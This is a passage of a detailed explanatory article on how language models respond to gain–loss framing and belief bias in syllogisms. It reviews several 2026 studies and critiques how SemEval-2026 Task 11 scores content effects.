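Every model had a smaller gap with two cards than with none. However, only two of the 18 results with cards were clearly within the 10-point threshold that Chandramouli and Gernand set for a gap that matters. GPT-4o-mini had a larger gap with four cards than with none.

The information may not have made the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards count against the gamble, and only the benefits card gives a reason to take it. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so cards favoring safety could change their choices much only under loss wording. That would shrink the gap between the two wordings even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before. A regression using odds instead of percentages, which is less affected by this ceiling,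 still showed an effect of loss wording for every model and number of cards except Qwen3 with two cards.

The change in format is another possible cause. A model answered in one step when it had no cards, but with cards it first chose what to read and then answered. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore also compared two cards with four, since both use the two-step format. The gap fell by a further 7 to 13 points in four models, but it rose by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini. The rise in GPT-4o-mini is hard to explain because the cards lean toward the safe option, yet the model gambled more under loss wording when it read more of them.

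For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from a single scenario, the outbreak described in terms of deaths. Across the card conditions, GPT-4.1 chose the safe program in 73% of those runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96% for both models in every other scenario. Without the outbreak, their gaps were at most 3 points. The models may have been following a pattern learned from the many published copies of the disease problem, or they may have been reacting to the explicit mention of deaths. With cards, testing these models only on the outbreak would have shown a much larger effect than testing them only on the reserve fund.

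Framing can also shift a model's probabilities without changing its choices. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev, which returns a probability for each option. In an edited framing scenario, Jev picked the sure option in all 1,000 runs, so its framing gap was zero. But loss wording still lowered the probability Jev gave the risky option, by 14 points when the sure option came first and by 7 points when it came second, whereas loss wording usually makes people more likely to choose the risky option.

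### Advice about a single action

People often ask chatbots for advice about a single option they are considering. Zhang and colleagues built their 240 scenarios around such requests, in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer disputes. In one, a user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The gain version states a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version states a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one. Each scenario also appears with a 20%, 40% and 80% chance of success.

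Recommendations changed in 32.4% of comparisons but reversed between yes and no in only 0.63%. Nearly all the changed recommendations were less favorable under loss wording. In 1,301 cases the model was uncertain under gain wording and advised against the action under loss wording, and in another 681 it went from yes to uncertain. Only 129 of the changes into or out of "uncertain" made the recommendation more favorable under loss wording.

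| Model | Recommendation changed | Reversed between yes and no | Rise in risk rating under loss wording (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

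GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the average considerably. The other six models average about 27%, and even the most consistent one changed its recommendation in more than a fifth of cases.

The ranking of the models in this table is less certain than the overall rate. Zhang and colleagues retested three of them on 32 scenarios in a conversational style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its recommendation in 32.0% of those comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.1%, the reverse of their order in the table. The smaller set of scenarios may partly explain the reversal.

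The models also rated how risky each action was, from 1 to 5. Loss wording raised these ratings more when success was less likely, by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, 0.29 at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%. One possible reason is that models react to the stated number without fully converting it into its complement. The loss version states the chance of failure, which is 80% when the chance of success is 20%, so the shift is largest where the stated number is highest. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

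The wording also affected the explanations. Three people rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording had produced them. They judged that responses to loss wording made the action sound riskier (3.51 against 3.24 out of 5) and gave more direct guidance (3.55 against 3.23). They found no clear difference in how certain the responses sounded.

The startup scenario doesn't include how much the user could gain or lose, so both "no" and "uncertain" are defensible answers.

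Framing also matters to professional analysts who ask a model to assess figures. *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, tested nine OpenAI models with 900 prompts each. The prompts covered ten investment scenarios and presented identical financial information positively or negatively. EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026) quotes one pair, which described the same client base as having 77% retention or 23% churn.

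Framing affected assessments of client retention and drawdown (the fall in an investment's value from its peak) more strongly and consistently than assessments in the other scenarios, which included credit defaults, stress testing and portfolio concentration. This variation is a reason not to quote a single framing effect for "finance". The churn example is attribute framing, so the defense based on leaked information applies here too, because an analyst who reports churn may be worried about it. But a firm that uses a model to score funds presumably wants the score to depend on the client figures, not on how the analyst feels about them.

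### One vote in two wordings

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested far more models than the other studies, but on only one problem. They asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine being a person voting for option A or B. Under the intended rules, everyone who votes A survives, while those who vote B survive only if at least half of all voters choose B.

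Wang and Zhang presented these rules in two ways. The individual wording describes what will happen to "you" after each choice, while the group wording describes what will happen to the voters if a majority chooses A or B. Each model answered each version 20 times in separate conversations. The models chose B in 4.3% of runs under the individual wording and 68.8% under the group wording.

The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, and Llama models went from choosing it 0% of the time to 85%. Claude models refused or gave no clear choice in more than a quarter of runs, but whenever they chose, they picked A under the individual wording and B under the group wording. The three DeepSeek models changed little, from 25% to 35%, and were the only family without a statistically significant change. Wang and Zhang used a temperature of only 0.1, which tends to make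 a model's repeated answers similar, so the 82 models are better evidence of a widespread effect than the 3,280 answers.

Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent and give a table in which every combination of votes has the same result under both. The table depends on details missing from the prompts. The comparison below separates what is written in the prompts from what a reader has to infer.

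| Situation | Individual wording | Group wording |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A, most people choose A | Stated: you survive | Implied: only B voters die |
| You choose A, most people choose B | Stated: you survive | Stated: everyone survives |
| You choose B, most people choose A | Stated: you die | Stated: you die |
| You choose B, most people choose B | Implied: you survive | Stated: everyone survives |
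| You choose B, the vote is an exact tie | Implied: you survive | Missing |

The tie hardly matters in a vote among all living people, but the other gaps matter more. Under the intended rules, A is safe whatever others do, and the only reason to choose B is to protect other people who choose it. The individual wording opens its rules with the guarantee that A voters survive and includes no statement that B can turn out well. Readers of the group wording have to combine an inference with a stated rule to see that A is always safe. The only outcome that the group wording explicitly describes as good for everyone is a majority for B, even though everyone would also survive if everyone chose A.

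The two versions therefore differ in what they make explicit, much as descriptions of the safe program in the disease problem mention only the people saved or only the people who die. A model that takes each prompt at face value has a good reason to choose A in one and a fair reason to choose B in the other. In an exploratory comparison consistent with this reading, models given the group wording chose B in 81% of runs without visible reasoning and 25% of runs with it. Writing out the rules may have helped the models notice that A was always safe, although Wang and Zhang did not compare the same set of models with and without reasoning.

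The study is strong evidence that most models respond to the way a prompt presents its rules, but weaker evidence that they make different choices when given equivalent descriptions. A cleaner test would state all the outcomes in both versions, change only the emphasis, and use several paraphrases of each version.

### Questions with a right answer

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests whether wording can keep a model from finding an answer it should be able to find. It uses 54,756 questions about 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and household robotics. Most of the questions suggest an answer, which may be right or wrong. In one legal case, a customer wants to know whom to name in a small-claims action against a national chain whose local branch has closed. The correct category is "courts". One question asks whether it is a courts question, and another whether it is a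 consumer question. Some versions put the suggestion more strongly, as in "This is a consumer question, right?", or add a reason for the wrong category, such as the customer's dissatisfaction with the store.

In gain–loss framing, "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" are both true, and neither favors an answer. By contrast, a question that presupposes a false answer introduces a mistaken idea that a good adviser would correct. Answers to such a question should be judged on accuracy, and consistency matters only because the facts of the case stay the same.

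Kim and colleagues also distinguish their test from tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Researchers usually measure sycophancy by having the user state an opinion or object to the model's answer. In FramingQA, the suggestion is part of the question, and Kim and colleagues attribute the errors to reasoning from a false assumption rather than to social pressure. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but their results can't establish it, because "This is a consumer question, right?" also reveals what the user believes. A sycophantic model would give the same wrong answer as a model that reasoned from the false assumption. One way to separate the two explanations would be to attribute the suggestion to someone the user disagrees with.

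Nine open models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) answered the questions on law, finance and medicine directly. They got 55% to 62% of neutral questions right in the multiple-choice version. Accuracy was 70% to 90% when the question favored the right answer and 48% to 62% when it favored a wrong one.

Answers suggested in the question influenced the larger models much less. When the question named an answer without giving a reason for it, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was right 84% of the time if the named answer was correct and 34% if it was wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 67% and 61%, so the difference fell from 50 percentage points to 6. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 60 points in the smallest model to 34 in the largest. The larger models were harmed less by misleading questions but also benefited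 less from helpful ones, as one would expect if they relied more on the case and less on the question.

Models did worse when a question named a wrong answer than when it only gave a reason for one. When Kim and colleagues added a reason favoring a wrong answer to an otherwise neutral question, the models answered correctly 67% to 85% of the time, more often than without the reason. The reasons came from the facts of the case, so they may have helped the models more than they misled them. When the question also named the wrong answer, accuracy fell to between 35% and 59%.

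On the benchmark's yes-or-no version, no model answered every question about even one case correctly. But the models averaged only 52% to 61% on these questions, where guessing would give 50%, and many leaned toward "yes" whatever the question. With about 63 questions per case, a perfect record was out of reach for models this close to guessing, whether or not framing affected them. The multiple-choice results are more informative. On those questions, the models were right on every version of a case between 1% and 35% of the time.

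The effect was smaller in a test where GPT-4.1 mini controlled a simulated household robot. The robot completed 55% of the task on average when the instruction suggested the right course and 52% when it suggested a wrong one, compared with 56% for neutral instructions.

In arithmetic comparison problems tested by Shafiei and colleagues, adding a single word to the prompt changed the models' answers. Adding "equal" raised the rate of wrong "equal" answers from almost zero to as high as 94%. The smaller models often answered with the added word in more than 90% of the problems where it was wrong. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 generally did so in less than 55%, except when the prompt suggested that the two totals were usually equal. When the models could reason freely before answering, most error rates fell below 30%.

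Some of these errors probably come from how the model words its answer rather than from its arithmetic. The correct label describes the second person's total relative to the first's, but the added sentence is about the first person, as in "Did Person A spend more". A model that replies "more" may have done the sum correctly and be describing Person A. Shafiei and colleagues found answers like this when they read responses that included reasoning in a fixed format. The model had often solved the problem and then stated the result using the word in the prompt, which the scoring counted as wrong.

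The results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 are consistent with this. When the prompt began with a hint that Person A often spends less, the model wrongly answered "more" in 51% of the problems where that error was possible, compared with 26% for a neutral prompt. A hint that Person A often spends more left the rate almost unchanged, at 28%. This pattern fits a model that follows the hint's meaning better than one that copies its words, because if Person A spends less, Person B spends more. The benchmark shows convincingly that a stray comparison can influence the answer, but the error rates overstate how often it makes the model miscalculate.

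### Size, direction and task

In the main gain–loss studies, models mostly shift in the same direction as people, but that direction depends on the task. In risky-choice framing, where a model chooses between a sure loss and a gamble, loss wording makes it more willing to gamble. In attribute framing, where it advises on a single action, loss wording makes it more cautious. For example, a health official who describes two programs by their death tolls may get a riskier recommendation, while a patient who describes one treatment by its failure rate is likely to get more cautious advice.

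The sizes of the framing effects are harder to compare. The largest gaps, of up to 79 points, come from tests that force a choice between options of roughly equal value. When a model has little reason to prefer either option, a small change in wording can decide most of its answers. Zhang and colleagues let their models decline to choose, and the models almost never switched from yes to no. A large gap on a forced choice between similar options is therefore weak evidence that wording would change a model's choice when one option is clearly better.

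Larger models also seem to resist framing only on some tasks. They were harder to mislead in both benchmarks with right answers, probably because a model that can solve a legal or arithmetic problem relies less on hints. But in the choices between a safe option and a gamble, Qwen3 had a 69-point gap despite having 235 billion parameters, over three times as many as the largest model in FramingQA. A more capable model can't find a correct choice there, because both options save 200 people on average.

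## How a belief-bias test for a language model works

A belief-bias test for a language model uses the same four kinds of problem as the 1983 experiments: valid and invalid syllogisms, each with a believable or an unbelievable conclusion. The researcher asks the model whether each conclusion follows from the premises. The researcher then has to compare groups of problems, because a single wrong answer doesn't show that the conclusion's believability caused the error.

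### Writing the problems

Researchers first choose logical forms. Each of the three statements in a syllogism can be one of four types, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The class that the premises share can come first or second in each premise, which gives four arrangements and 256 forms in total. Only 24 of these are valid, as Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) note in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. About 91% of randomly chosen forms would be invalid, so a model could do well by rejecting everything. Researchers therefore usually use similar numbers of valid and invalid problems.

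Researchers then fill each form with content that makes the conclusion believable or unbelievable. The examples below are adapted from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026).

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. All robins are birds. So all robins have feathers. | All mammals can walk. All whales are mammals. So all whales can walk. |
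| Invalid | All flowers need water. All roses need water. So all roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. All mice need oxygen. So all mice are insects. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form, so a model that responded only to form would treat them alike. But one argument has a false premise, "All mammals can walk", while every premise in the other three is true. This is hard to avoid because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. A model that rejects an argument because a premise is false would therefore seem to be reacting to an unbelievable conclusion.

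A false premise may make a model less willing to accept an argument, whatever its conclusion. The cigarette problems from 1983 control for this by using each pair of premises twice, once with a believable conclusion and once with an unbelievable one. Any effect of a false premise then lowers acceptance of both versions and largely cancels out when they are compared.

Many tests also include a neutral control made of nonsense words. Poddar and colleagues started from 40 syllogisms. In one, all calculators are machines and all computers are calculators, so some machines are not computers. In its nonsense version, all blargs are zimons and all glorps are blargs, so some zimons are not glorps. Both versions are invalid, since every zimon could be a glorp. The researchers also made a copy of each version with the premises swapped, for 160 problems in total.

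The nonsense-word control shows how well a model handles a form when it has no beliefs about the content. If a model accepts an invalid argument 40% of the time with a believable conclusion, 25% with nonsense words and 10% with an unbelievable conclusion, belief raises its acceptance rate in the first case and lowers it in the last. A separate measure of how consistently the model follows form is the share of the 40 syllogisms on which it gives the same answer to every version.

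### Asking the question

The prompt should make clear that the model is to judge only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. In *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014) told student participants to assume that the premises were true and to answer "valid" only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

Poddar and colleagues asked models to reply "correct" if the conclusion followed from the premises and "incorrect" if it didn't. Their basic prompt doesn't tell models to assume the premises are true, and "correct" can also mean "true" in everyday English. A model that answers "incorrect" to the whale argument may be marking the claim that whales walk as false. As in the 1983 experiments, clearer instructions would make it harder to blame errors on confusion about the task.

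Researchers also have to decide how to treat answers that vary between runs. At temperatures above 0, Poddar and colleagues asked each question up to ten times, stopped early if the first five answers agreed, and used the majority answer. The majority answer is more stable but doesn't show how often the model gave it. A model that accepts an argument in six runs out of ten gets the same result as one that always accepts it, so the test would miss a change in belief that moves the acceptance rate from 60% to 100%.

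### Scoring the answers

The simplest score compares problems on which logic and belief agree with problems on which they conflict. Congruent problems are valid with a believable conclusion or invalid with an unbelievable one. Incongruent problems are valid with an unbelievable conclusion or invalid with a believable one. The congruence gap is

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{congruent}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{incongruent}}$$

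Suppose a model answers 100 problems of each kind, with these results:

| Kind of problem | Answered "valid" | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 95% | 95% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 75% | 75% |
| Invalid, believable | 40% | 60% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 10% | 90% |

The model's overall accuracy is 80%. It gets (95 + 90)/2 = 92.5% of congruent problems right and (75 + 60)/2 = 67.5% of incongruent ones, a gap of 25 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 32 points.

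Psychologists have traditionally used acceptance rates instead, meaning how often people answer "valid". Trippas, Handley and Verde describe three indices built from them. For the invented model, they are:

- The logic index adds the acceptance rates for the two valid kinds and subtracts those for the two invalid kinds: 95 + 75 − 40 − 10 = 120.
- The belief index adds the rates for the two believable kinds and subtracts those for the two unbelievable kinds: 95 + 40 − 75 − 10 = 50.
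- The interaction index shows whether validity has more influence when the conclusion is unbelievable. The model accepts valid arguments 65 points more often than invalid ones if the conclusion is unbelievable and 55 points more often if it is believable, so the index is 10.

Half the belief index is 25, the same as the congruence gap. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, use some simple algebra to show why. Let $H$ be the acceptance rate for valid arguments and $F$ the rate for invalid ones, with subscripts for believable and unbelievable conclusions. Then

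$$\text{gap} = \frac{H_B + (1 - F_U)}{2} - \frac{H_U + (1 - F_B)}{2} = \frac{H_B + F_B}{2} - \frac{H_U + F_U}{2}$$

The right-hand side is the average acceptance rate for believable conclusions minus the average for unbelievable ones. The congruence gap therefore measures how much more often a model labels an argument "valid" when its conclusion is believable, even though it looks like a measure of accuracy.

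The equation holds only if all four kinds of problem have equal weight. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which made their set uneven. Their totals imply 18 valid believable problems, 58 valid unbelievable, 20 invalid believable and 64 invalid unbelievable. A model that always answered "invalid" would get 64 of the 82 congruent problems right (78%) and 20 of the 78 incongruent ones (26%), a gap of 52 points even though belief had no influence on its answers. Averaging the four accuracies with equal weight reduces this gap to zero, but the nonsense problems should still be grouped separately.

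### Does belief change the reasoning or the threshold?

A model may accept believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones because it is worse at telling which believable conclusions follow from the premises. In that case, belief damages its reasoning. Or it may be equally good at telling which conclusions follow in both cases but say "valid" more readily when the conclusion is believable, so that belief changes its answers without damaging its reasoning.

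Signal detection theory, a method from research on perception, separates the two. It assumes that each argument gives an impression of strength, and that a person answers "valid" when the strength is above some threshold. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, where strength follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups, the distance between their averages is

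$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A lower threshold raises both acceptance rates and leaves $d'$ unchanged.

For the invented model, $d'$ is 1.645 + 0.253 ≈ 1.90 when the conclusion is believable and 0.674 + 1.282 ≈ 1.96 when it isn't. The model tells valid from invalid arguments about equally well in both cases, although the interaction index of 10 seems to show that it reasons better about unbelievable conclusions. The two measures differ because the same change in strength has less effect on a percentage that is close to 0 or 100.

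Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs*, argued that the traditional interaction index had misled psychologists for decades. The index assumes that as a person's threshold for accepting an argument falls, the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments rise by equal amounts. A graph of one rate against the other, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC), would then be a straight line. Dube and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer, which let them plot the rates at several thresholds. The points formed a curve, and the results for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on the same curve. They concluded that belief shifts the threshold without affecting people's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments.

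Rotello and Heit show that a shifted threshold can easily look like a problem with reasoning. In one of the 2010 experiments, participants judged abstract arguments, half of which were valid. One group was told that 85% were valid, and another that 15% were. Treating the first group's answers as responses to believable problems and the second group's as responses to unbelievable ones gives an accuracy of 74% on "congruent" problems and 44% on "incongruent" ones. This 30-point gap appears even though the arguments had no believable or unbelievable content.

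Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied that the line is straight when people give plain yes-or-no answers, and that a different model fitted the data better. In their model, belief affects both the threshold and the quality of reasoning. Dube and colleagues answered that Klauer and Kellen's model fitted better only because it was more flexible.

Later evidence mostly supports Dube and colleagues on the average effect. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability had no general effect on how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones. The effect did depend on the person, however. *The SDT model of belief bias*, by Trippas, Handley and Verde, also reports that believability affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones.

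Another way to remove the threshold from the test is to show two syllogisms and ask which is valid. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Verde and Handley found no belief bias when people saw both arguments at once, but did find it when people could view only one set of premises at a time. The same design would work for language models if the researcher randomizes which argument comes first.

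The criticism applies to Poddar and colleagues' congruence gap. They argue that it doesn't, because their models give yes-or-no answers instead of confidence ratings, but Rotello and Heit's algebra requires only yes-or-no answers. A gap in a model's accuracy is good evidence that believability changes its answers, which is what belief bias means, but not that the model reasons less well about believable conclusions.

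To test the stronger claim, researchers can report all four acceptance rates and compare $d'$ for believable and unbelievable conclusions. The 2018 meta-analysis found that $d'$ from yes-or-no answers is adequate for people, but it may not be for language models. The measure also becomes infinite when a model accepts all the valid arguments or none of the invalid ones, as strong models often do.

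Researchers have a better option if a model answers directly and the software reveals its token probabilities. They can treat the probability of "valid" as the strength of the argument, vary the threshold for counting an argument as valid from 0 to 1, and plot the full ROC curve for each kind of conclusion.

### The SemEval-2026 dataset

SemEval is a recurring workshop at which research teams compete to build the best system for a set language problem. Task 11 in 2026 was about judging syllogisms without being influenced by their content. It had four subtasks:

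| Subtask | Languages | What the system had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Judge validity |
| 2 | English | Judge validity and pick out the relevant premises from a longer list |
| 3 | Twelve | Judge validity |
| 4 | Twelve | Judge validity and pick out the relevant premises from a longer list |

The twelve languages were English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Portuguese, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. The training set was entirely in English. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026), it contained 960 syllogisms, with 234 to 246 of each of the four kinds.

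The wording of the problems varies more than in a textbook. One training problem starts from the premises that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and concludes that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. A system has to recognize "it is certain that no fish belong to the class of mammals" as a "no A are B" statement before it can check the logic. Some errors therefore come from misreading the sentences, and these errors can be more common on the unbelievable problems if those have stranger wording.

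In subtasks 2 and 4, irrelevant premises surround the argument. For example, a system might have to pick "all roses are flowers" and "all flowers are living things" as support for "all roses are living things", and leave out "some roses are red". If the argument is invalid, the system should pick no premises. Muhamad and colleagues found that a language model working alone often chose premises on a related topic over the two that supported the conclusion. When a model first rewrote the argument in a standard form, it sometimes included an irrelevant premise, which turned an invalid argument into a valid one.

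Some of the labels are debatable. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, looked at the 21 errors their system made on 500 of the training problems and attributed ten to wrong labels. In one, the premises are that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, but the dataset labels as invalid the conclusion that all birds are flightless. They found no such mistakes among its ten errors on the test set, but six of those came from ambiguities about which logic applied. "It is not true that any flower is a plant" can mean that no flower is a plant or that not all flowers are.

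Labels can also depend on whether the logic assumes that every class has members. From "all roses are flowers" and "no flowers are trees", it follows that some trees are not roses, but only if trees exist. Aristotle's logic assumes that they exist, while modern logic doesn't. Akinfaderin and Diallo found seven similar arguments in the training set, all labeled valid. A system that follows modern logic would be marked wrong on them even if their content didn't bias it.

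### The content effect and the combined score

SemEval's organizers measure the influence of content with two averages. Let $A$ be the accuracy on each kind of problem, with $V$ and $I$ for valid and invalid and $B$ and $U$ for believable and unbelievable. The intra-plausibility content effect compares valid with invalid arguments at the same level of believability:

$$C_{\text{intra}} = \frac{|A_{VB} - A_{IB}| + |A_{VU} - A_{IU}|}{2}$$

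The cross-plausibility content effect compares believable with unbelievable arguments of the same validity:

$$C_{\text{cross}} = \frac{|A_{VB} - A_{VU}| + |A_{IB} - A_{IU}|}{2}$$

The total content effect, $CE$, is the average of the two. (Kartáč and colleagues swap the two names, which leaves the total unchanged.)

SemEval's task page describes the ranking as the ratio of accuracy to total content effect. The formula that Kartáč and colleagues and Akinfaderin and Diallo give is different:

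$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + CE)}$$

The official results match this version of the formula. Kartáč and colleagues' system had an accuracy of 95.29% and a content effect of 3.21 on subtask 1. The formula gives 39.1 for these values, and the official score was 39.08. A plain ratio of accuracy to content effect would give 29.7 and would be undefined for a system with no content effect. Subtasks 2 and 4 replace accuracy in the formula with the average of accuracy and F1, a measure of premise selection. F1 is high only if a system finds most of the relevant premises and picks few irrelevant ones.

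The next table shows these scores for the invented model and three extreme cases. The accuracies are in the same order as before: valid believable, valid unbelievable, invalid believable, invalid unbelievable.

| Model | Four accuracies (%) | Overall accuracy | Congruence gap | Intra | Cross | Total content effect | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 95, 75, 60, 90 | 80% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 18.8 |
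| Always says "valid" | 100, 100, 0, 0 | 50% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 10.1 |
| Follows belief alone | 100, 0, 0, 100 | 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 8.9 |
| Right half the time on every kind | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |

A model that always answers "valid" and one that follows belief alone have the same overall accuracy, but the congruence gap and the cross-plausibility effect clearly distinguish them. The total content effect distinguishes them less well because half of it measures a preference for one answer. It is therefore 50 for the model that always answers "valid", even though content has no influence on that model.

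This happens in real systems too. Akinfaderin and Diallo tested a method in which a language model translated each argument into logical notation and a program checked the result. Translation errors usually broke valid arguments, so the method called too many of them invalid. Its accuracies were 50.5%, 53.9%, 98.0% and 97.2%. Its content effect was about 26, close to the invented model's, but its congruence gap was −2 points, so it showed almost no belief bias.

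The cross-plausibility effect isn't a pure measure of belief bias either, because it ignores the direction of each difference. Suppose that, on both valid and invalid problems, a model gets 90% of the believable ones right and 70% of the unbelievable ones. Its cross-plausibility effect is 20, but its congruence gap is zero. Believable content helps this model reason, which is a content effect in the broad sense. It isn't belief bias, because the model is no more likely overall to accept a believable conclusion than an unbelievable one.

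### Why tiny effects can decide the ranking

The combined score drops steeply as soon as the content effect rises above zero. On a test with 48 problems of each kind, about the size of SemEval's 191-problem test for subtask 1, a system with no errors scores 100. A single error lowers one of the four accuracies by about 2 points, which raises the content effect to about 1 and cuts the score to 58. A system that makes four errors, one on each kind of problem, ranks far higher, with a score of 98, because it has no content effect.

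Kartáč and colleagues found that the problem persists in larger tests. With 1,000 problems, one error still lowers an otherwise perfect system's score by more than 15 points.

They also worked out how large a content effect to expect from chance alone. If a system has the same true accuracy $a$ on every kind of problem and the test has $N$ problems of each kind, the average measured content effect is approximately

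$$200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}$$

As with the frame consistency score, taking absolute values makes random variation look like an effect. With 48 problems of each kind, an unbiased system that is 98% accurate would have an average content effect of about 2.3, which is enough to reduce its score to less than half that of a perfect system.

The same noise hides a flaw in how the metric scores inaccurate models. A model that guesses at random has no true content effect, so in a very large test its score would approach 50, higher than the 39 that the 95% accurate system received. In a test of SemEval's size, chance differences would typically lower the guessing model's score to about 16.

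When Kartáč and colleagues compared the subtask 1 submissions with simulated systems that had no bias, only four had a significantly larger content effect than chance would produce. The ranking of the others is therefore weak evidence of which were more biased. They may still have been biased, because with 48 problems of each kind and 95% accuracy, the confidence interval for the congruence gap extends about 6 points each way, so the test could easily miss a real bias of a few points.

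## What belief-bias tests have found

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), a Google DeepMind study, was one of the first detailed comparisons of belief bias in language models and people. The researchers tested five models on syllogisms, simple comparisons and a puzzle called the Wason selection task. The models were Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and the medium (PaLM 2-M), large (PaLM 2-L) and instruction-tuned large (Flan-PaLM 2) versions of PaLM 2. Much stronger models have since replaced all five, but the study is still useful because the researchers also gave the questions to 985 people recruited online.

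### Syllogisms and simple comparisons

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new syllogisms, since the models might have seen the classic ones in training. They made twelve sets of four arguments, one of each kind. The arguments within a set use the same three classes, such as reptiles, animals and flowers. They instructed both people and models to assume that the premises were true.

People and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed than when they conflicted. The regression results imply these accuracies for three of the models:

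| Model | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict | Congruence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% | 31 |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% | 42 |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% | 58 |

By the same measure, the students in the three 1983 experiments had gaps of about 39 to 65 points, so these models were roughly as biased as people. PaLM 2-M did much worse than chance when belief and logic conflicted, which means it usually went with belief. PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5 were more logical. They accepted most valid arguments, but also a fair number of invalid ones, especially those with believable conclusions.

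The way researchers extract an answer can hide the bias. Lampinen and colleagues took the answer whose probability rose most when the problem was added to a standard prompt, which corrects for a model's general preference for one phrase. When they instead took the most probable answer, several models called every argument valid, so their answers couldn't show belief bias. The models that still gave both answers favored believable conclusions, as before.

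The bias also depends on how the question is asked. When Chinchilla had to pick the valid conclusion from a list, it was far more accurate than chance and showed relatively little bias. Trippas, Verde and Handley found that people behave similarly when choosing between two arguments.

The simple comparisons take one step. In one, the model is told that seas are smaller than puddles and has to say whether puddles are therefore bigger or smaller than seas. People and models got nearly all of these right, and belief had no significant effect on their accuracy. But when the right answer contradicted real-world knowledge, the models were less confident, meaning that the difference in probability between their top two answers was smaller.

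### Errors that don't come from belief

A model can also misjudge a syllogism for reasons unrelated to belief. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) looked for such errors with syllogisms about classes that have no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. They gave each of the 64 possible pairs of premises to four sizes of PaLM 2 and three of Llama 2, all now superseded. The models had to choose among eight possible conclusions or answer that nothing followed. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 139 people from an earlier experiment.

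Of the 64 pairs, 27 have a valid conclusion. On these, people were right about half the time and the best PaLM 2 model about 75% of the time. For the other 37, the right answer is that nothing follows. The PaLM 2 models almost never gave that answer, and people were also reluctant to give it, though much less so.

The models also made some of the same mistakes as people. When told that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. People chose the valid conclusion, that some chemists are not artists, only 3% of the time.

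These results matter for belief-bias tests because a model that avoids saying "nothing follows" may accept invalid conclusions whether or not they are believable.

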